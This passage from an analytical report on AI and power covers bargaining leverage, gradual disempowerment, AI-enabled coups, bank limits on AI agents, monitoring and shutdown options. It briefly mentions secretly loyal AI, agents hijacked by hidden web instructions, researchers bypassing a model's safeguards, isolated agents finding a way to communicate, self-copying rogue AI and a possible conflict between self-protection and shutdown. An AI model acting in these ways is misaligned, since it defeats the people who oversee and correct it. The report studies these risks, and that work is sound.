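Now suppose three firms make identical chips, and each could fill the whole order. If one asks for 25, another can win the order by asking for 24. Undercutting is profitable at any price above 5, so the price falls to 5. All three firms then earn half of what they earned before AI, while the AI keeps 40. It needs the chips as much as before, but no single firm can withhold them.

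Mohseni proves this result for any number of identical human groups greater than one. The firms could avoid this outcome by bargaining together. If they sold the chips for 25 and shared all their earnings, each would end up with about 12, although each could gain by secretly offering a lower price. Limited capacity would also help the firms, because if each could make only a third of the chips and the AI needed them all, any one firm could block the deal.

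In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce about 92% of its output without human help. Everyone else depends on the AI's alignment much sooner. When it can produce half its output alone, they need it to have an alignment of 0.81 out of 1 to stay better off than before AI. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and lose more in a conflict. Without those assumptions, ordinary people would stay better off at that point even if the AI had no alignment.

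### What each group controls

Computing power is an obvious possible chokepoint. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. But these firms compete, so a customer turned away by one may be able to go to another. A supplier whose product has no close substitute could have more leverage than a much larger firm that rents out data centres. Owners of computing power also depend on electricity, land, investors and paying customers, and governments can limit their power through permits, competition law and export controls.

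AI developers control how their models behave and who can use the strongest ones. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect successful developers to collect payments from the whole economy as companies and governments replace workers with AI. Developers depend on computing power and, for now, on skilled staff who can resign or report misconduct. Competition also limits what developers can charge, especially since open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. It would limit them less if one developer kept a much stronger model to itself.

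States control law, taxation and armed force, and the US government has gained influence over which models reach the public. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. States depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they rely on private developers for their AI. Courts, voters and other states can check a state's power.

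Workers control their labour, and household spending determines much of what the economy produces. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Most workers are in the same position as the three chip firms, because an employer can hire someone else. Unions help by having workers bargain together, but they can't recruit AI systems that compete for the same work. Workers also need wages to live, which limits how long they can strike. They would keep their votes if they lost their jobs, but those votes give them power only while officials and soldiers respect the result.

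AI systems control whatever people delegate to them, from purchases to hiring. But they depend on computing power, electricity and maintenance, and their owners can usually retrain or replace them. An owner who can easily do so holds most of the power. It is less clear who holds power over the combined results of many agents' dealings. Baronchelli points out that each person authorises an agent to bargain, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains. He thinks a few platforms will probably govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

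In *The Digital Gorilla*, the legal scholars Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, holding power alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They trace five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Their claim is about what AI systems do, so it doesn't require the systems to be conscious or legal persons. Their proposals are for liberal democracies with market economies.

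This framework helps identify power that an economic analysis would miss. For example, an AI adviser that owns nothing could still shape what millions of voters believe. But the framework groups together parties whose interests conflict. "Enterprises" includes both a chip monopolist and a corner shop, and "AI" includes agents that work for rival owners. Calling AI an actor could also help a company blame its system for a decision the company could have prevented. The framework is therefore more useful for finding where power has moved than for predicting who will keep it.

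### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. If AI removes that dependence, humans could slowly lose influence without any AI system plotting against them. This process, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, could happen simply because firms, governments and individuals keep making choices that benefit them at the time.

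A firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may outpace a rival that waits for human approval, so competition pushes firms to delegate these decisions to AI. Employers must also pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers but not for AI. When people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes them easier to replace. As wages shrink, households can buy less, and firms have more reason to serve other automated firms instead.

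These changes make the state less dependent on workers. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40, and the state taxes both at 30%. It collects 18 from workers and 12 from owners. After automation, output rises to 300, but workers earn only 30 and owners 270. The state now collects 9 from workers and 81 from owners. Its revenue has tripled, but the workers' share of it has fallen from 60% to 10%, so neglecting their education and health would do much less damage to its budget. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse orders, and help the state stop protests before they grow.

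Culture could lose a similar safeguard. In the past, ideas needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems could write, recommend and repeat ideas without relying on people to spread them. They could also find the messages that best exploit human weaknesses faster than people learn to resist them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could use such messages to win public support for weaker regulation, which would let them automate more and repeat the process.

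People might remain comfortable while losing control. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing art but little influence within modern states. In a worse outcome, the exception Smith recognises, AI-run firms would outbid people for land and energy.

Individual links in this chain have precedents. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes. But no one has measured the whole process, and Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The links can also work in people's favour, since public opinion can lead to laws that restrain companies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological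 progress. If AI stopped improving while it still depended on people for important work, people would keep some leverage.

### Wages after full automation

Wages could rise for years before workers lost their leverage. Mohseni cites work by Restrepo (2025) and by Korinek and Suh (2024) in which, once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace a worker. If $3 of computing can do an hour of bookkeeping, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $3 for it.

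Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages first grow and then collapse before automation is complete. Suppose that designing a house involves ten tasks and AI learns to do nine of them almost for free. An architect who does only the tenth can help design many more houses, so each hour of the architect's work is worth more. But as AI takes over similar tasks elsewhere, more people compete for the human work that is left, and wages eventually fall. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that workers' position is secure.

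The result doesn't establish how low wages would go. If computing power stayed scarce, as Smith expects, replacing a worker could remain expensive. Wages could then support a comfortable life even as workers' share of national income fell towards zero. Workers would still have much less influence over what the economy produced.

### The intelligence curse

Governments and companies that earn their money from AI could lose their incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse. They compare it to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that taxes workers gains when schools make those workers more productive, but one funded by oil needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port.

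The share of revenue that comes from a resource doesn't determine how a state treats its people, though. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Norway is one of the world's wealthiest countries, while the World Bank estimates that almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

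Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocratic ruler for decades, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from Eibl and Hertog, who argue that rulers provide more welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

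If so, people without economic leverage can still have political leverage. Drago and Laine doubt that this political leverage would survive advanced AI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts easier to detect and defeat. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

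Norway offers more hope because it was already a stable democracy with an effective, largely honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. The evidence suggests that strong institutions need to come before the new wealth, though they might not be enough if AI also replaced the people who staff them.

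### How a small group could seize a state

A coup normally needs many helpers, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems did most of the work, so the plot needed only ten people, that chance would be about 90%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. Forethought's summary of their report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup. It describes three dangers:

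- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a government might rely on systems that secretly serve someone else.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

These are possible routes to a coup, and the argument doesn't establish how likely one is. History does show that a scarce military technology can concentrate power. Drago and Laine cite the research paper *Anarchy as Architect* on the effects of bronze and iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to equip large armies, and power became less concentrated. Advanced military AI could similarly concentrate power if one group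 controlled it, or spread power more widely if many did.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers would prevent any one developer from controlling all of a state's AI, but it would do little to stop a head of state whose orders all the systems obeyed. The systems would therefore also need to refuse illegal orders.

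### People with weaker agents

People could also lose power through many small disadvantages that they don't notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents negotiated without human help to buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. The employees later carried out the deals from one market, where the agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and together made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two simulated markets, each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

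For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. At that rate, someone who used Haiku to sell ten items and buy ten would end up about $51 worse off than someone who used Opus. The items averaged about $20 each, so that is about 13% of their total price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so people with the weaker model couldn't make up the difference that way.

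The employees didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They gave Opus's deals an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They could compare results from all four markets, including a second one that used only Opus. In real life, people would see only their own deals, which would make the disadvantage even harder to notice.

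This was a small, friendly market among volunteers from the same company, and both models came from one developer. It doesn't show how large the gap would be in negotiations over wages, rent or insurance. But if better agents cost more, people with more money could get better terms in many transactions, and developers would have some control over who got the better agents.

People who don't use AI at all may face a different disadvantage, because AI systems may prefer text written by AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. When GPT-4 wrote the model's description, the models chose that product 89% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78% and 61%) and films (70% and 58%). The study used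 only 13 human judges and models that are now old.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, notes that the models were not told who had written each description, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship. People who wrote their own text would lose out either way. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found no clear sign that models favoured their own writing over other models'. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. People might therefore need an AI model to write for them, but not necessarily the one that will judge the result. Competition between developers could then keep the price down.

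### How people could keep some leverage

If work no longer paid enough to live on, people could live on income from AI companies they owned. Norway's oil fund, for example, is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and a 3% return would pay each citizen about $9,000 a year. Drago and Laine expect whoever owns capital when AI replaces workers to keep a permanent advantage, so ownership would have to be widespread by then. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that owners would keep their power. They cite Millidge's example of English landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. On this view, people would need shares in the newest AI companies as well as older ones.

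Taxes on AI revenue could also support people, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest using some of the money to keep people involved in important sectors. But households would then depend on a state that needed them less and less. A country with high AI taxes might also fall behind countries with lower ones, so governments would need to coordinate.

New kinds of human work would preserve people's leverage. Mohseni accepts that AI might never become independent of humans if new tasks for people keep appearing. Many parents would prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine reply that the state would have less reason to fund schools, and parents without jobs couldn't pay for them. Even with funding, teachers who could easily replace one another would drive down each other's pay. A musician whose fans wanted to hear them in particular would have more leverage, but few people are in that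 position.

AI may also spread slowly. Few Israelis changed banks even after a reform made it easy, and robots may take longer to replace manual workers than AI takes to replace office workers. Drago and Laine acknowledge that cultures and institutions resist change, but they expect economic incentives to matter more in the long run. A slow transition would still give voters more time to act while the state needs their taxes and labour.

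Kulveit and colleagues suggest using that time to require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems can own, and make democratic procedures faster and more representative. They also propose AI delegates to represent individual people's interests, although Project Deal suggests that everyone would need delegates of similar quality. They warn that companies will have more reason to evade such rules as compliance becomes more expensive, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment altogether. Delay would make the task harder, because a legislature that waited until AI companies provided most of its tax revenue would have to regulate the companies it depended on.

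## Standing rules for large populations of AI agents

Some limits on AI agents can apply at all times without stopping the agents' work, much as speed limits apply to traffic. Large US banks began imposing such limits in October 2026, before any agent had caused a bank run.

### One transfer under the banks' limits

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, an AI assistant that can pay through a digital wallet, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks had caught outside agents attempting transactions that the banks' policies forbade.

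*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the different limits banks have chosen. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make payments, but customers can give certain outside services read-only access to their account information. JPMorgan Chase is shutting out other companies' agents while it builds its own tools. Bank of America is limiting agents until it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

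Suppose a customer asks an agent to move $8,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one at another bank paying 4%. Under a rule like the one Bank of America favours, the transfer could go through five steps:

1. The agent asks the bank to send $8,000 to the new account.
2. The bank checks which agent is asking, who owns it and whether the customer appointed it.
3. The bank checks that the agent may request transfers of this size.
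4. The bank shows the customer the amount and the recipient, and the customer approves.
5. The bank settles the payment by sending the money, and records who requested and approved it.

At JPMorgan, the transfer would stop at the second step. At Citi, an approved service could read the balance, but the customer would have to make the payment.

The fourth step protects the customer only if the approval covers the specific payment. A general permission to "manage my savings" would let a faulty agent send the money to a fraudster. Federal Reserve governor Barr wants banks to verify explicit consent for each specific action, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026). Similarly, under draft European Union payment rules, an agent buying something at a customer's request could not skip the usual security check by passing the purchase off as a shop-initiated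 payment, according to Berryman's *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026).

Asking a person to approve each payment also slows a bank run to human speed, which gives the bank more time to find cash. But people who receive many requests may approve them without reading them. Even a read-only agent could warn all its users at once that a bank looked weak, and they could withdraw their money themselves.

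### Identity and proof of authority

The second step fails if the agent logs in as the customer. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) reports that customers give agents their passwords, so a bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. A bank needs to know who is responsible for the agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that regulators are converging on two questions: what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and how to hold institutions accountable for agents they deploy themselves.

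*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests giving agents digital credentials that others can check. For example, a bank could sign a credential stating that an agent may request transfers of up to $10,000 for one customer. Anyone who trusted the bank could verify the signature, and changing the amount would invalidate it. The group's later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also proposes tying every agent to a verified legal owner. Agents created by other agents would inherit that tie, so an agent couldn't escape responsibility by passing a job to a new copy.

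Identity credentials for agents make impersonation harder and misconduct easier to trace, but they require a registry and reduce privacy. They also give little information about how an agent will behave. For example, an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, and the agent will still hold valid credentials.

### Limits on actions and speed

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage when it goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, and get access only to the tools and information the role requires. A hijacked analyst could then leak the data it was working on, but it couldn't make payments. Narrow roles make agents less useful, though, and several agents with individually harmless permissions may still be able to cause harm together.

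Speed limits have to suit the danger. A cap on requests per agent would stop one agent from flooding a bank with them, but it wouldn't stop a run in which 1,000 agents each made one request to empty an account. A cap on how much money each customer could move per hour would stop that run. The bank in the earlier example had 100 in deposits, 20 in cash and a loan that took five hours to arrange. If no customer could move more than 2% of their original balance per hour, the bank would still have at least 10 in cash when the loan arrived. But the cap would also delay a customer who needed the money for a house purchase that day, and customers who expected a stricter cap might withdraw early.

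A small charge on each transaction is a gentler way to slow agents down. Moving $10,000 for one day to an account that pays 0.1 percentage points more earns less than three cents, so a five-cent fee would stop agents from switching banks for gains that small. The fee wouldn't stop a panic, because if an uninsured customer's agent saw a 1% chance of losing the whole $10,000, leaving would be worth about $100.

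### Trading halts

A halt suspends transactions while the agents keep running. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic halts in stages. If trading rose suddenly or one group seized an unusual share of resources, the agents involved would first face higher fees or slower service. If that failed, the market would pause all non-essential activity until overseers understood the problem.

Halts interrupt feedback loops in which each reaction sets off another. The five-second pause during the Flash Crash is encouraging evidence, but it is one case, and it worked partly because it gave investors time to notice that prices were too low. A pause would help less at a bank that depositors correctly believed to be insolvent, since they would still want to withdraw their money when it reopened.

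Trading halts harm people who need to trade during the pause. They can also fail because agents learn the threshold. If a market halts at 1,000 trades per second, a group of agents may stay at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the triggers hidden and changing them, as auditors do with surprise checks. But honest firms would then find it harder to know what was allowed or to challenge a halt they thought unfair.

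### Liability and sanctions

If the $8,000 goes to the wrong account, the fault could lie with the customer's instructions, the model, the software around it, the bank's checks or another agent's deception. Albu reports that US officials think the law may need to clarify who is liable, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law.

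Clear liability gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, and a bond ensures there is money to pay victims. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit money before taking on a high-stakes task and forfeit it after malicious or negligent behaviour. If an agent could gain $100 by cheating, overseers catch one cheat in four, and a caught cheat must also return the $100, the bond has to exceed $300 to make cheating unprofitable. This would shut out honest owners without $300 to spare. Insurance would be cheaper for them, and insurers could refuse to cover agents with poor safeguards.

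When many agents cause harm together, it may be impossible to say which one was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single legal entity, as the law does with a company. This could work for a team that one firm operates, but it wouldn't help with a bank run in which thousands of unconnected agents each followed lawful instructions, because none of them did anything wrong. Preventing that kind of harm requires limits that apply before the agents act.

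### Separate institutions

A bank that writes the rules for agents, keeps the records and decides disputes with customers has a conflict of interest, because it is a party to the disputes it decides. Giving each job to a separate body would reduce that conflict. A legislature or regulator could set the rules, independent monitors could watch for violations, and a court or tribunal could hear appeals. This costs more and takes longer, and platforms in different countries might still not accept the same court.

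All these bodies face the problem that agents act faster than people can investigate. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI monitors would flag suspicious transactions, an automated system would place temporary holds and gather evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. If agents make 10 million transfers a day, the monitors flag one in 1,000, and the automated system resolves 99% of those, people must decide 100 cases a day, or 10,000 if traffic grows a hundredfold.

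Monitors need to watch groups as well as single agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI able to do everything people can do might first appear as a network of narrower agents that buy one another's skills, so tests of each agent would miss it. They propose tracking which tasks groups can do that no member can do alone, and looking for clusters of agents that work together unusually closely.

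One proposal assumes that every safeguard will sometimes fail, so it combines four layers: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Like the AI critics in Drexler's proposal, these layers protect people best if they don't all miss the same problems, so monitors shouldn't run on the same model as the agents they watch.

### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* calls a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another a sandbox economy. It classifies these economies by how separate they are from the human economy and by whether somebody designed them:

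| | Designed | Emerged without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate | A sealed market for experiments | Agents trade mainly with one another because they find it hard to deal with people |
| Open | A supervised pilot in which agents manage a university's electricity | Agents take part in the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is drifting towards the bottom right, where a crash among agents could quickly harm people. They would make the boundary less open, for example by giving agents their own currency. If agents could exchange only $20 million of it for dollars each day, they could withdraw no more than that daily, even in a panic. But the boundary would protect people less if firms borrowed real money against their agents' holdings. A completely sealed economy would be safe but useless, since its agents couldn't buy or sell anything that people wanted.

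No single party controls how open the boundary is. The banks made it less open when they shut agents out of accounts, but a customer may still be able to let an agent pay through a wallet like the one Muse uses.

A designed economy could also share out resources more equally. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of giving everyone the same budget to bid for what they want. Suppose two users each get 100 credits to bid for ten hours of computing and ten hours in an automated laboratory. One mostly wants computing and the other mostly wants the laboratory. At 10 credits an hour, each can buy all ten hours of their favourite. This passes Dworkin's envy test because neither would prefer what the other bought. If both wanted only computing, equal budgets would get them five hours each, while budgets of 300 and 100 credits would get them 7.5 and 2.5 hours.

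Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. A better agent might need five hours for a job that takes a weaker one ten, and it might also bid more skilfully. People without agents would get nothing unless someone represented them. A user could also claim several budgets under false names, so the scheme would need proof that each account belongs to a different person. One existing method is iris scanning, which some people would refuse.

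These are designs, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying them in small pilots before anyone relies on them.

### Asking AI systems to protect human power

The rules so far restrain agents from outside. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham instead propose giving AI systems the aim of increasing people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. This requires the AI to have a model of how the world works and of how people would act if they had a given goal, but it doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals.

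The version in Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measures one person's power as

log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + ...),

where each *C* is the person's chance of reaching one possible goal, reduced if reaching it takes time. The sum inside the brackets is roughly the number of goals the person can choose to reach. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂(1 + 1) = 1. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a 50% chance of reaching any one of them and scores log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. Squaring the chances therefore makes reliable options count for more.

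The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours the weak. If *X* is a person's effective number of goals, one version of the total is

−log₂(1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + ...).

Suppose one person can reach 16 goals and another only one. The total is about −0.09. If each could reach four, the total would be 1. Letting the first person reach unlimited goals would raise the total only to 0, so the AI would raise it more by helping the second.

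This objective also gives the AI a reason to make promises. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) has the AI assume that people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. An agent that committed never to move its user's savings without approval would let the user plan with more confidence, which counts as an increase in the user's power.

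Both papers model a single AI system dealing with several people, so they don't show what would happen if only some systems adopted the objective. The bank example suggests that partial adoption could hurt the users of the systems that did. The bank could repay 20% of deposits from its cash, or 80% if it also sold its loans in a hurry. An agent that cared about all the depositors might leave its user's money in place to keep the bank open. The bank would survive if agents holding 80% of deposits did this, but if agents holding only 20% did, the others would take everything and the cooperative agents' users would be left with nothing. Customers would then have good reason to choose more selfish agents.

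Adoption would therefore probably need a common requirement, and someone would have to check that each system followed it. The AI's model of the world could also be wrong. Heitzig and Potham expect a system with this objective to accept correction, but also to protect itself from harm so that it can keep helping people. These aims could conflict if the system wrongly believed that being switched off would leave people worse off.

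### What current law covers

Existing laws on advanced AI mostly deal with one developer at a time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

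The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Under its voluntary code of practice, developers should consider whether a model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. This provision comes closest to addressing interactions between systems, but each developer assesses only its own model.

None of these laws sets out how agents from different developers should identify themselves to one another or how fast they may trade. If agents from five developers caused a bank run while each worked as intended, the developers might have no incident to report. Competition law, payment rules and stock-exchange halts cover some dealings between agents, but lawmakers wrote most of them for people and simpler software.

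### Platform power and surveillance

Rules for agents can give a great deal of power to whoever enforces them. Limits on agents protect bank customers' money, but banks also have a financial reason to keep out agents that pose no danger. Paying 3% on the idle deposits discussed earlier would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo close to half of their combined earnings, according to an estimate that Albu cites. One way to separate the two motives is to require banks to apply the same checks to their own agents as to outside ones. If a rival's agent met the same standard and a bank still let only its own agent move money, the bank would be restricting competition.

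A central registry creates a larger danger. Its operator could exclude a person's agents from much of the economy, and a full record of their transactions would reveal what the person buys, fears and plans. Tomašev and colleagues would limit what the record reveals by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement without revealing the underlying facts. An agent could prove that it had enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. It could also prove this in a new way each time, so that observers couldn't link its transactions.

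That privacy makes monitoring harder, because overseers look for collusion by linking the transactions of agents that claim to be independent. A compromise would be to keep owners' identities sealed unless a court allowed investigators to see them. Someone would still have to hold the sealed records, and *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that powerful people or the AI systems themselves could take control of such central infrastructure. Dividing control among several bodies would make this harder, but if all of them had to agree before halting transactions, a run that lasted minutes could be over before they acted.

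## Shutting down or withdrawing AI systems, and the harm it could do

Permissions and trading halts restrain AI agents while they keep running. If those limits fail, someone may have to shut the agents down. Harsher shutdown methods also stop more things besides the dangerous system. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who could do it | How fast | What it would stop | Who would suffer |
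|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending one agent | Its owner or developer, or a firm that blocks its access | Seconds to minutes | That agent, but not copies elsewhere | Its user and anyone waiting for its work |
| Withdrawing a model | Its developer, perhaps on a government's orders | Hours | Every agent that uses the developer's servers to run the model | Customers without a good substitute |
| Cutting off a data centre | Its operator, the power company or a government | Minutes to hours | Everything that runs there | All the data centre's other users |
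| Disconnecting networks | Many network operators and governments together | Hours to days | Much of the AI's spread and coordination | Almost everyone |
| Destroying infrastructure | A state with the necessary weapons | Quickly, once the weapons are ready | Whatever needs the destroyed equipment | Whole populations, perhaps for years |

Even suspending one agent can do harm if it stops halfway through a job. Suppose a hospital's agent has cancelled an old order for medicine but hasn't yet placed the new one. If the hospital suspends the agent then, no medicine will arrive unless somebody notices. A record of unfinished tasks would let a person or another agent take over.

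### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that day. With better identity checks, it could have cut off fewer people.

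The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing this, but if the report is right, the withdrawal did little to limit attackers.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often, and these went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

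Programmers seem to have lost little. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the withdrawal with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and how many were accepted within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to 4.3, so the true effect could be zero.

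Most of the developers switched models. During the suspension, 75% of their pull requests named Opus 4.8, which had stayed available. The share naming Fable 5 fell from 82% before the withdrawal to 27% after the model returned.

This is good evidence that losing a model does little harm when a close substitute is available. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the work, because projects already accepted about 93% of these developers' pull requests before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the accepted changes were approved by the developers who wrote them. The developers had also had only three days to come to depend on the model, and losing a model after building a business around it for two years could be much worse.

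CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a commentator who said that British companies were testing the model and British hospitals were piloting it. The consultancy Gartner advised firms to separate the processes that could move to another model from those that needed the most capable models. A hospital can usually pause a pilot for three weeks, but it might not be able to wait that long if it had already replaced its old system.

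### Cutting off a data centre

If a dangerous system is running in a known data centre, the operator can disconnect the building or cut its power. That also stops every other customer's work there, and it can affect many people who aren't customers. According to a 2016 estimate, 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in one county in Virginia.

That estimate comes from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study. Vermeer thinks that if authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to those targets would probably be better than using more extreme measures. But developers run leading models in many data centres at once, and a system that had copied itself could keep running elsewhere. Operators also can't assume that a system will stay contained while people decide what to do, since the agents in the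 July 2026 incident found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to be isolated.

### Disconnecting the internet

Vermeer's study concerns the worst case, in which an AI system is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He looked for measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. One was to shut down the internet, so that copies of the system could no longer spread or coordinate.

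He considers three ways to do this. The first is to persuade or force the largest network operators to stop directing traffic to one another. Nearly all of them would have to act together, and many are outside the United States. The second is to disable the central servers of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most names would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

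The third way is to physically disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling a small number of the busiest would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in any useful amount of time.

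Any of these methods would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and power grids. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

### Destroying electronics with a nuclear pulse

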